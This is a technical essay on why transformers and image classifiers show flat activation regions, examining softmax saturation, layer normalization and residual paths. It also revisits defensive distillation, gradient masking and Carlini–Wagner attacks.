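# Why transformers and classifiers have regions where small changes do nothing: built-in saturation or learned structure

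## Flat regions, how they are measured and what could cause them

A flat region of a neural network is a set of inputs, or of internal activations, within which changes have little effect on the output. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at some layer for a given input. The boundary between two flat regions is a narrow zone where a small change has a large effect. Researchers have described flat regions in language models and image classifiers, under names like activation plateau, stable region and basin. Their cause is unclear. Flat regions might arise simply because several functions inside a network level off over part of their range, whatever the weights are. Training might also have set the weights so that small disturbances die out as they pass through the layers.

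Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model from Alibaba, continues the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet" and "The house at the end of the street was in" with "a". In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the activation at the last word after the first of the model's 24 layers, for the first prompt (A) and the second (B). They then ran the first prompt repeatedly, replacing that activation with points along the straight line from A to B, in 50 evenly spaced steps, and measured how far the output had moved. The output barely changes at first, then jumps and stays close to the second prompt's output for the rest of the way.

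If the remaining 23 layers were a linear map, the output would cover a tenth of the distance after a tenth of the steps, and the curve would be a straight line. Any bend in the curve therefore comes from the nonlinear components, and a transformer has only a few kinds of those.

### Where the four suspects sit

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of it, each layer adds to a token's vector x twice:

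x′ = x + Attention(LN(x)), then x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer a matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Four components in this chain could level off:

- Layer normalization, the LN in the formulas, subtracts from a vector the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Before that last step every vector of d coordinates ends up on a sphere of radius √d, so a change that merely lengthens the centred vector has no effect at all. Llama 2 and Qwen2 use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction.
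- The softmax inside attention turns a head's scores s for the available tokens into weights, exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), and the head adds up information from the tokens in those proportions. Once one score lies far above the others its weight is close to 1 and can hardly grow.
- The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. With ReLU, max(0, h), a unit puts out nothing until its input h passes zero. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Both are flat on the low side only: well above the threshold the slope is about one.
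- The final softmax applies the same formula as the one in attention to the logits and gives the probabilities of the next token.

Attention has one more source of curvature. Moving the last token's vector changes both its query and its key, so the token's score against itself is quadratic in the movement. A quadratic has no flat tails, so this source is not on the list.

A convolutional image classifier has a shorter chain of operations. It passes pixels through layers of local filters with ReLU units, then through a last linear layer that gives one score per class, and finally through a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. It has no attention, and its usual normalization is batch normalization, which uses stored averages after training and is therefore a linear map plus a constant. Only two of the four possible causes remain, ReLU and the final softmax.

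Saturation is the general term for levelling off. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a survey, calls saturation hard when the slope is exactly zero beyond some point, and soft when the slope reaches zero only in the limit. By this definition, ReLU saturates hard on the low side, while GELU and both softmaxes saturate softly. A softly saturated function still passes on a small part of a change, which large weights in later layers could in principle amplify, whereas a hard-saturated one passes on nothing.

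### What the curves measure

An experimenter has to choose a path through activation space and a way to measure the effect of moving along it. Either choice alone can make the plot of effect against distance nonlinear.

The simplest path is the straight line A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1. If A and B have equal length and an angle ω between them, the midpoint is shorter by the factor cos(ω/2), which is 0.71 when they are at right angles. Janiak and colleagues expect most such lines to stay close to the sphere near which a model's own activations lie, but by this arithmetic they do so only when A and B point in similar directions. The direction also turns unevenly along the line. When A and B are at right angles, it turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. Because layer normalization passes on the direction, a straight path can put a mild S-shape into the curve even where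 the network has no flat regions.

Constant-norm interpolation rotates the activation instead. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turn an activation a by an angle θ towards a direction d:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. The length stays the same throughout. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, follow such a circle all the way round. They had tried straight lines first and ran into trouble far out on them: in models that normalize before each update, what the layers add to a very long vector approaches a constant, and the output is then just the input plus that constant. They also track how fast the output moves as the angle grows. High speed means that the layers spread neighbouring points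 apart, and low speed means that they pack them together. A hybrid of the two paths rotates the direction and lets the length pass gradually from that of A to that of B.

Interpolation starts and ends at real activations, while a random perturbation only starts at one. A random perturbation can therefore show where a flat region ends, but it cannot be expected to find a second one on the far side. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed activations in random directions both in a straight line, up to a step as long as the activation itself, and on the sphere, up to the opposite point at 180°. A random direction can be drawn with all directions equally likely, or aimed at a random point from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and the choice matters a good deal. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating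 Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, proposed an improved baseline for such comparisons, which need one because a direction can only count as unusually sensitive relative to some set of ordinary directions.

Where a flat region ends also depends on the threshold used. Heimersheim and Mendel measured how far they had to push before the output probabilities shifted by a fixed amount. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first used a single threshold for all directions, but dropped it because, on one of their measures, the most responsive directions reacted up to about 70 times as strongly as the least responsive. They now set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. The widths of flat regions are therefore hard to compare across experiments.

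For the effect itself, write F for everything that the network computes after the intervention. The distance from the starting output is d(α) = ‖F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)‖, and the relative output distance is d(α)/d(1). A second version uses both endpoints,

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x, A and B now stand for outputs: the current one and those at the two ends. Either quantity is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, and either has a blind spot. An output that circled around its starting point at a constant distance would look flat in d(α)/d(1), which can also exceed 1 if the output overshoots. The two-endpoint version stays between 0 and 1 but equals one half for every output equally far from both ends, however far off that is.

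Neither shows how much the output changed in total. A straight curve could therefore mean that the network has no flat regions, or that both endpoints lie inside the same one and the division has stretched a tiny total change to the full scale.

The usual measure of change in the output probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p and q are the probabilities without and with the perturbation. It is zero when the two agree. For small changes in the logits, it grows with the square of the change, so a plot of KL divergence against perturbation size starts out flat at every activation in every network, trained or not. An L² distance grows in proportion to the change from the start. A flat start in a KL curve therefore means little unless it is compared with a curve from another activation or another network.

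### How flatness spreads, and the way round it

Consider a plain network without residual connections, in which each layer multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinearity. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, write its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that says how each output responds to a small change in each input, as a product over layers. For three layers the chain rule gives

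J = D₃W₃ · D₂W₂ · D₁W₁

where W holds a layer's weights and D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the layer's units at the current input. A small change δ at the input moves the output by about Jδ. If all the slopes in D₂ are zero, J is zero, no matter what the other layers do. No layer has to be that extreme, either: ten layers that each halve a change leave a thousandth of it.

The Jacobian describes a single point, but a flat region has some extent, so the product must stay small along a whole stretch of the path. The relative output distance must still go from 0 to 1 over the full path, so if it changes little near the ends, it must change quickly in the middle. For example, if the first 40% and the last 40% of the path each account for 5% of the movement, the middle 20% must account for the other 90%, which is 4.5 times the average rate. Some of the sharpness of a boundary therefore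 follows from the flatness around it.

Transformers and many image classifiers have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, cover both kinds of network with one formula: each factor of the product becomes DW + a·1, with 1 the identity matrix, a = 0 for a plain network and a = 1 for an ordinary residual one. Now set the slopes in D to zero. The factor is not zero but the identity, and the change passes through untouched. Multiplying out two blocks with Jacobians B₁ and B₂ gives

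(1 + B₂)(1 + B₁) = 1 + B₁ + B₂ + B₂B₁

and the lone 1 is the direct path, along which a change reaches the end without going through any block. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, made this argument for image classifiers and added that the 1 is hard to cancel, since the other terms would have to come to −1 for every example in a training batch.

Saturation alone does not make a flat region in a transformer's residual stream. If every block were saturated, the interpolated activation would travel along the direct path to the end, and the curve would rise in a straight line. A flat region could arise if the blocks subtract the change they receive, so that their Jacobian is close to −1 in the direction of the path. The remark by He and colleagues does not exclude this, since it concerns gradients over whole batches in training and not one direction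 at one activation. The blocks could also make the change relatively small by adding a much larger one at the boundary. Suppose that a change of size 1 passes straight through, while crossing the boundary makes the later layers add a vector of size 20. The relative output distance then stays below about 5% before the jump, and the curve looks flat although nothing has removed the change.

### Three questions that sound like one

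"Is the flat region due to the softmax?" can mean several things. Whether a component can go flat can be worked out from its formula. Whether training drives it into its flat range depends on the weights and the data. Even a perfectly sharp boundary produced by training might not fall where the meaning of the input changes.

Tanh units in older networks show the difference between built-in saturation and learned structure. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1 in any network that uses it. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) compares a tanh unit from a network trained without noise with one from a network that received noise at its units' inputs during training. The first unit takes values across the whole range, while the second stays at the extremes, where the slope is nearly zero and the noise has hardly any effect. Both units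 use the same function, so the difference is learned. Noise does not always push units towards saturation. *Noisy Softmax* (2017) describes a method for image classifiers that injects noise at the final softmax to postpone its saturation. Saturation can also occur without learning. If the random initial weights of a tanh network are multiplied by a hundred, nearly all its units will saturate before training begins.

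Testing whether a boundary separates different meanings requires evidence from outside the curve, such as image labels, the tokens the model predicts on either side, or a human judgement of which prompts are alike. In the opening example, the predicted word differs between the two ends, but one hand-picked pair cannot show that boundaries in general follow such differences.

### What each test can prove

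Removing a component tests whether flat regions can exist without it. If they remain, the component is not necessary for them. But a large network seldom works after a component is removed unless it is trained further, and other parts may take over the missing component's role during that training. If the flat regions disappear, the component may have caused them, or removing it may have damaged the network in other ways.

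Another method is to freeze a component by holding its output constant along the path, for example at its average over all the steps, while everything else responds. The trained weights stay the same. If freezing the MLPs straightens the curve, then variation in their outputs was necessary for the flat region. This doesn't show that the ReLU or GELU threshold itself was responsible, because freezing removes the response of both the nonlinearity and the learned matrices around it. The direct path would also give a straight line if every block were frozen, so the informative result is which component can be frozen without straightening the curve.

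The most direct check on a built-in explanation is an untrained network, which has the same formulas with random weights. If it has flat regions, training is not necessary for them. If it has none, the formulas alone are not sufficient, at least at that scale of weights. In the random plain networks of Pennington and colleagues, the average squared stretching over L layers is χ to the power L, where χ depends on the variance of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinearity. Changes shrink layer by layer when χ is below one and grow when it is above one. An untrained network tests only one setting of χ, and the comparison does not show which component is responsible.

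Comparing real with random activations changes only the starting point, since the formulas and weights stay fixed. Finding flat regions only around real activations rules out explanations in which the network is equally insensitive everywhere. How much more the comparison shows depends on how closely the random activations resemble real ones. Finlayson and colleagues make three kinds. Norm-matched activations have random directions and realistic lengths. Shuffled activations swap each coordinate independently among real activations, which preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but removes the correlations between them. Gaussian activations are drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and full covariance of the real ones. A difference that appears only with the crudest kind may only reflect an unusual input, and Heimersheim and Mendel warn that their own comparison may just mean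 that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

The easiest test is to measure the output before it reaches the suspected component, which requires no change to the network. This suits components at the end of the network, especially the final softmax. If the curve is already flat at the logits, or in the residual stream before them, the final softmax cannot have flattened it. Janiak and colleagues measured after the last layer and before the unembedding, so the final softmax did not affect the curve from "very" to "in". If a curve is flat only in the probabilities, the softmax flattened it, but the learned weights still determine how large the logits are and therefore whether the softmax reaches its flat range.

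## The final softmax: distilled image classifiers and language-model probabilities

Researchers have suspected the final softmax of causing flat regions for longer than they have suspected the other three components. About ten years ago, it produced such regions in image classifiers, and researchers at first mistook them for a real gain in robustness.

### Where the softmax stops responding

Write z for the logits and p for the probabilities, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Raising one logit raises its own probability and, through the sum in the denominator, lowers all the others. Differentiating gives

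∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ when j is not i

In matrix form this is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and ppᵀ contains the products pᵢpⱼ. If one class has probability 1 − ε, the other classes share the remaining ε, and no entry of the matrix is larger than ε in absolute value. The matrix therefore goes to zero as ε does. By the chain rule, the derivative of the probabilities with respect to any earlier activation, or to the pixels, also goes to zero, unless the derivatives of the logits grow as fast as 1/ε.

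With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap g between the first class's logit and the second's, and the first class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Reducing the gap from 10 to 8 lowers this probability from 0.99995 to 0.99966, a change of 0.0003. Reducing it by the same amount from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, which is about 1,600 times as large a change and switches the predicted class.

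The softmax cannot move a decision boundary, however flat it gets. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and multiplying all logits by a positive number does not change which is largest. If two networks' logits differ only by a factor of 100, both assign any given image to the same class, although one may give it a probability near 60% and the other a probability that a computer rounds to 100%.

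The same matrix governs the KL divergence. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives it for small changes in the last hidden state. Written for a small change δz in the logits, it comes to

KL ≈ ½ δzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) δz

which is half the variance of δz across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. If one token holds nearly all the probability, there is hardly any variance, and the KL divergence hardly responds.

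The model's initial confidence affects how wide a flat region looks. Heimersheim and Mendel measured some of their widths by the size of the push needed to reach a KL divergence of 0.5. With two tokens, a logit gap that starts at 0.5 has to shift by about 2.1 to reach that threshold, while a gap that starts at 10 has to shift by about 9.6. If the logits move at the same steady rate in both cases, the second KL curve stays below the threshold more than four times as long, only because the model started out more confident. Two KL curves are therefore comparable only if they start from similar levels of confidence.

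### Defensive distillation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation to make such examples hard to find. The method divides the logits zᵢ by a temperature T, so the softmax computes exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T). A first network trains at a high temperature, such as 100. Its output probabilities on the training images become the labels for a second network of the same size, which trains at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs with T set back to 1.

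Papernot and colleagues started from the fact that, if the logits stay fixed, raising T shrinks the derivative of every probability with respect to every pixel. They believed that training would encode this low sensitivity in the weights, so that it would remain when T was set back to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

Their results looked very good. The attack ranked pixels by the network's Jacobian, set the most promising ones to an extreme value, and changed at most 112 pixels. They ran it on 100 test images with each of the nine wrong classes as a target. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy barely fell. The attack also had to change about 14% of the pixels in an MNIST image, up from 1.55%. The mean size of the derivatives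 was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. A plot of the output around these images would have shown wide flat regions.

The assumption that the logits stay fixed is wrong. During training the network fits z/T to the labels, and it can do so by making z about T times larger. The logits stay enlarged when T returns to 1, so after training at T = 100, a gap that would have been 10 is about 1,000. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that on MNIST the summed absolute size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. In 32-bit arithmetic e⁻ᵍ rounds to zero once the gap g is a little over 100, so most of the computed derivatives were zero.

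The original results already suggested this. On CIFAR10, Papernot and colleagues reported an accuracy of 81.39% for the network distilled at T = 20, and an average confidence of 81.06%, counting wrong answers as zero. Dividing the confidence by the accuracy gives an average confidence of 99.6% on the images the network classified correctly. They also distilled at T = 1, which keeps the second round of training and the probability labels but does not enlarge the logits. The attack then succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST and 92.78% on CIFAR10, about as often as without any defence, so the protection depended on raising the temperature.

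Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the derivatives, and by simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled network, the repaired attack reached its target class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They say the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the results give no evidence that the distilled network was harder to fool.

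*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a longer paper from the same year, avoided the softmax altogether. Its attacks minimized the difference between the largest logit among the other classes and the logit of the target class. The distilled networks were not flat when read out at the logits, before the softmax, and the attacks succeeded on every image.

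Distillation increased the average distance to an adversarial example with a randomly chosen target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR10, measured as the L² norm with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner call this almost no added value, which slightly understates the gain on CIFAR10, where the distance nearly doubled. Their better evidence is a series of MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, in which temperature and distance had a correlation of −0.05. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the nearest adversarial example that the new attack could find stayed equally close, so the flatness of the output did not measure how far distillation had moved the boundary.

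They also fooled the distilled network without using its derivatives. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, changing each one until that network misclassified it with high confidence, and these examples fooled a distilled network too. A success rate near 100% required a logit margin of 40, compared with 20 between two ordinary networks.

Saturation of the softmax does not explain why two other attacks failed on distilled networks. The first is a variant of the original pixel-ranking attack that uses the logits. Carlini and Wagner explain that it treats all logits alike, so a rise from −100 to −90 in a class with almost no chance of being chosen counts as much as an equal change in the leading class, and larger logits make this mistake worse. The second is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount according to the sign of the derivative.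 Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, had reported that distillation stops this attack too. Dividing the logits by T did not make it work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Other attacks found adversarial examples close by, so the failure is not evidence of a distant boundary.

The flat regions in the distilled classifiers had both a built-in and a learned cause. The softmax levels off by its formula, and training at a high temperature made the network's logits so large that nearly every image landed where the softmax is flat. Neither cause affected where the decision boundary lay.

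### Gradient masking today

Researchers now treat defensive distillation as a standard example of gradient masking, in which the network looks safer than it is because its gradients are useless to an attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, already classed it that way. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, states the current view that "gradient masking does not make a model secure."

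The ballot classifiers show that plain training is enough to saturate the output when a network can solve its task almost perfectly. Unlike the distilled classifiers, they were ordinary networks, trained without any attempt to enlarge their logits. Their task was easy and had two classes, mark or no mark. On the first step of a standard attack, a small convolutional network had a computed gradient of exactly zero for all 500 filled-in marks, and a ResNet-20 did for all 1,000 marks and non-marks. In these cases the confidence was 1.0 to four decimal places. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces the zeros to the final softmax and the limits of 32-bit arithmetic, and avoids them by using a loss based on differences between logits.

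Newer defence papers often include a check for masking. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports the size of the loss gradient at the input (a median of 1.67, with 90% of values between 0.44 and 5.72) and compares computed slopes with the change in the loss over small steps. Only the gradient size would reveal a saturated softmax. Where the loss is flat, the computed slope and the change over a small step are both zero, so the two would agree perfectly.

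*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training image classifiers at high temperature makes them much more robust to gradient-based attacks. That may be true, but distilled networks also appeared robust to these attacks. Such a result is evidence about the decision boundary only if attacks on the logits, or adversarial examples from another network, also fail.

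*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies all logits by a new random positive number at every query. This changes the confidence scores but not the predicted class, so the decision boundary stays where it was. An attacker who can see only the scores gets misleading estimates of the slope.

### Language models read before the softmax

A language model also ends in a softmax, over tens of thousands of tokens, so its flat regions might have the same cause as those of the distilled classifiers. If so, the logits should change steadily along an interpolation path while the probabilities stay flat.

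Janiak and colleagues measured distance in the residual stream, before the unembedding, and their curves are already flat at both ends, so the final softmax does not cause the flatness. They also plotted the difference between the logits of the two tokens that the model predicts at the two ends, which has a more direct meaning than the distance. In one pair of prompts, "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he was" leads to "late", and the same words ending in "had" instead of "was" lead to "been". Along the path between them in Qwen2-0.5B, the logit of "been" minus the logit of "late" follows much the same course as the distance. The two other dissimilar pairs they tried behave the same way.

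A logit difference involves no softmax, but the plot covers only three hand-picked pairs. It also rescales each difference to run from 0 to 1, so it does not show their original sizes. The residual-stream result has broader support because its median curves are computed from 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts per model.

The same result holds in a different set-up for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. Heimersheim and Mendel changed activations at the input of the second layer and recorded the L² distance between activations late in the network, as well as the KL divergence. The flat stretch around real activations appears in both measures. Its presence in the L² curve means that neither the softmax nor the built-in flat start of a KL curve can explain it.

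The discussion below their post includes another test, which readers could easily over-interpret. One commenter had argued that flat regions are to be expected in a working model, because correct behaviour seldom depends on small variations in the input. Heimersheim agreed that this sounded reasonable but replied that it doesn't explain how the model becomes insensitive. One possible mechanism he raised was that the perturbation reaches the last activations at full strength and then disappears in "layer norm, unembed, or softmax shenanigans", that is, in the final conversion of an activation into probabilities.

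To check this, Heimersheim and his collaborators perturbed layer 12 instead of layer 2. At layer 2, a push towards another real activation had changed the output sooner than a push towards a random one. If the final conversion of activations into outputs caused that difference, it should also appear when the push comes right before the conversion. Heimersheim reports that the difference disappeared at layer 12, and he concluded that the conversion did not cause it.

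The reasoning is sound, but the control is a single sentence in a comment, without a plot, a number of prompts or a measure of spread. It also concerns only the difference between two kinds of direction, and the comment does not mention whether the curves at layer 12 still started flat. In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the post saying that he had become less confident in the direction result, because baseline effects he had since found with Lee might explain much of it. The layer-12 test therefore shows at most that the final conversion does not produce the difference between directions, which may itself have come largely from the choice of random directions. The late-layer distances are much better evidence about the flat regions themselves.

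Janiak and colleagues made a related comparison that does concern the flat regions, interpolating in Qwen2-1.5B once after the first layer and once after the seventh. The curves from the seventh layer still jump near the middle, but less sharply. We would expect this if the layers after the interpolation produce the jump, since fewer of them remain after the seventh layer. However, the curves were compared only by eye, and activations after the seventh layer also differ from those after the first in other ways.

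### How often language models are confident enough

The softmax could still make the curves that researchers measure from the probabilities flatter. How much flatter depends on how often a language model is as confident as a distilled classifier or a ballot reader.

Mabrok measured the prediction margin, the top logit minus the runner-up, at about 1,800 token positions from Wikipedia articles in each of six models. These were small (124 to 160 million parameters) and larger (1 to 1.5 billion) versions of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. The median margin ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 across the models. Between 40% and 51% of positions had a margin below 0.5, and the 95th percentile was only 1.5 to 1.8.

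If the top logit leads the second by a margin m, the top token's probability is at most 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which it would reach if the two leading tokens held all the probability. At the median margins, this limit is 62 to 66%. Even at the highest 95th percentile, 1.76, it is 85%, where the slope of a two-way softmax is still half its maximum. By these figures, the gap of 10 in the two-class example is far larger than is normal for a language model, and the gaps of a distilled classifier are larger still. At a typical position in these models, changing the logits readily changes the KL divergence.

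The exact numbers may be unreliable. They come from one preprint by a single author. Text contains many nearly forced tokens, such as the second half of a split word, so a ceiling of 85% at 95% of positions seems low. Confident predictions should have large margins and low entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, but the rank correlation between margin and entropy was only −0.16 to −0.23. Mabrok attributes this to entropy depending on the whole distribution, while the margin depends only on the top two tokens. The models are also old and small by current standards. The larger version in each family had the higher median margin, so current models may well saturate more often, and a prompt with one obvious continuation could saturate any of them.

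A higher rate of confident predictions would make KL curves from such positions less trustworthy. It would not affect the curves from the last residual stream or the logit differences, which are already flat before the final softmax is applied.

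## Layer normalization: GPT-2 with its normalization removed

An experiment can exclude the final softmax by measuring the output before it. Layer normalization cannot be excluded this way, because a transformer applies it to the input of every attention block and every MLP. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so it contains 72 of these normalizations, plus a final one before the unembedding. The two remaining options are to work out from the formula what normalization can do to a curve, or to remove it from a trained model and measure the curve again.

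### What the formula does to a small change

For a vector x with d coordinates, layer normalization computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A tiny constant inside σ prevents division by zero and makes no difference here. The formula for RMSNorm is

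RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, with r = √(Σ xᵢ²/d)

The division is the only nonlinear part of layer normalization, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Subtracting the mean is linear, and γ and β can be folded into the matrix that follows. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) treats layer normalization, without γ and β, as RMSNorm applied to a centred vector. Apart from the centring, conclusions drawn from GPT-2's formula therefore also hold for models that use RMSNorm, such as Qwen2.

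Let y = (x − μ)/σ be the vector, of length √d, before γ and β come in. If x changes by a small δ, the subtraction removes the average of δ, the standard deviation changes by yᵀδ/d, and the division scales everything by 1/σ. Collecting the terms gives the Jacobian

J = (1/σ)(I − 11ᵀ/d − yyᵀ/d)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is now the vector of d ones. The matrix 11ᵀ/d extracts the part of δ that is equal in all coordinates. The matrix yyᵀ/d extracts the part along y, which only makes the centred vector longer or shorter. Layer normalization discards both parts and multiplies the rest by 1/σ. For RMSNorm the term 11ᵀ/d is missing, and r takes the place of σ.

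The insensitivity to these two parts is exact and built in, but it covers very few directions. OLMo-1B, an open language model whose layer normalization has no γ or β, has activations with 2,048 coordinates, so normalization ignores 2 of 2,048 directions. In Qwen2-0.5B, it ignores 1 of 896. In either model, normalization removes on average about 0.1% of the squared length of a push in a random direction.

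The insensitivity to length also holds only for a single block, not for the whole transformer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes a layer as h + F(Norm(h)) and notes that the output of F depends far more on the direction of h than on its scale. If h doubles in length, F adds the same vector to a longer one. The sum 2h + F points in a different direction from h + F, so the length of h affects the next block's output.

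All other changes are scaled by the factor 1/σ, which does not act like a threshold. If an experimenter pushes a centred vector of length R by a distance t at right angles to itself, its direction turns by arctan(t/R). It turns fastest at t = 0 and half as fast at t = R. A flat region has the opposite profile, with little response near the starting activation and a strong response further out. If R doubles, a push has to be twice as long to have the same effect, so the flat region and the boundary both become twice as wide and the response curve keeps its shape.

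### How a straight path can imitate a boundary

Normalization can still bend a curve if the experimenter moves along a straight line between two activations, A and B, because the direction of the vector turns fastest in the middle. If A and B have the same length and the angle between them is θ, the vector at the midpoint is cos(θ/2) times as long as at the ends, so 1/σ is 1/cos(θ/2) times as large. The path is also perpendicular to the vector at the midpoint, so normalization discards none of the movement there. At the ends, part of the movement runs along the vector, and only the fraction cos(θ/2) of each step turns it. Together, the two effects make the direction turn 1/cos²(θ/2) times as fast at the midpoint as at the ends.

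| Angle between A and B | Length at the midpoint | Speed of turning, midpoint against ends | Share of the turn in the middle fifth of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 1.33 | 22% |
| 90° | 0.71 | 2 | 25% |
| 120° | 0.50 | 4 | 32% |
| 150° | 0.26 | 15 | 49% |

An even turn would put 20% of the movement in the middle fifth. The distortion is slight at 90° but obvious at 150°. It is a problem because many measured curves also jump in the middle of the path. If A and B differ in length, the turning is fastest closer to the shorter one. For this effect alone to put 90% of the movement in the middle fifth, A and B would have to be about 176° apart.

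Janiak and colleagues did not correct the vector length along their straight lines, citing the high dimension of the space. But high dimension by itself is a reason to correct it, since two independent random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

Janiak and colleagues' own results are a better defence than this argument. They also interpolated along straight lines in models with random weights, which contain the same normalizations, and the curves came out close to linear. If normalization and the straight path were enough to produce a sharp jump, these models should have shown one too.

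The constant-norm rotations used by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim and by Finlayson and colleagues avoid the problem, as does the hybrid path that Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) used to look for the source of flat regions in GPT-2 Large. However, these corrections apply only to the layer where the experimenter inserts the activation. Later layers add their own vectors, and the length of the sum can still dip along the path.

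### Longer vectors in later layers

The factor 1/σ also changes from layer to layer, because activation vectors tend to get longer as they pass through a transformer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analyses, they grow by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small (1.11 per layer), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B (1.08 per layer) and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base (1.33 per layer). In the training runs of *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), the variance of the layers' outputs increases with depth, and the MLPs' contributions grow faster than attention's.

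Normalization may encourage this growth. A block receives only the normalized vector, so it has no direct information about the original's length, which it would need to cancel an existing component exactly. It is easier to add a larger component on top. The growth makes it harder for later blocks to have an effect, because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes this point and proposes an architecture to counteract the growth. The standard models in its comparison reached norms up to 120 times larger.

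A perturbation inserted early and carried along the direct path keeps its size while the activation vector grows, so it becomes smaller relative to that vector. This can help make a curve look flat. Suppose activations become 4.3 times as long between the interpolation and the readout, and the angle between A and B stays the same. The two outputs are then 4.3 times as far apart as A and B were, and the direct path supplies only 23% of that distance. If the blocks' contributions stayed constant over the first 40% of the interpolation, the relative output distance would reach just 9% by that point, without any block cancelling the perturbation. If activations became only 1.5 times as long, it would reach 27%, and the curve would hardly look flat.

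Growth makes a flat region possible but does not produce one. The curve in this example is flat because the blocks' additions stay constant, and normalization does not explain why they do. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but call Gemma a notable exception. This might be related to the weak growth in Gemma-2-2B, but that is only a guess, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find flat regions in Gemma-2-9B.

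The effect of growth is clearer in a comparison of how much noise different layers tolerate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) made this comparison in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, using OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer open model, at 37 points early in its training. At every layer, a linear classifier learned to tell sentences with a morally loaded verb, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the activations and recorded the noise level at which the classifier's accuracy fell below 60% (guessing would give 50%).

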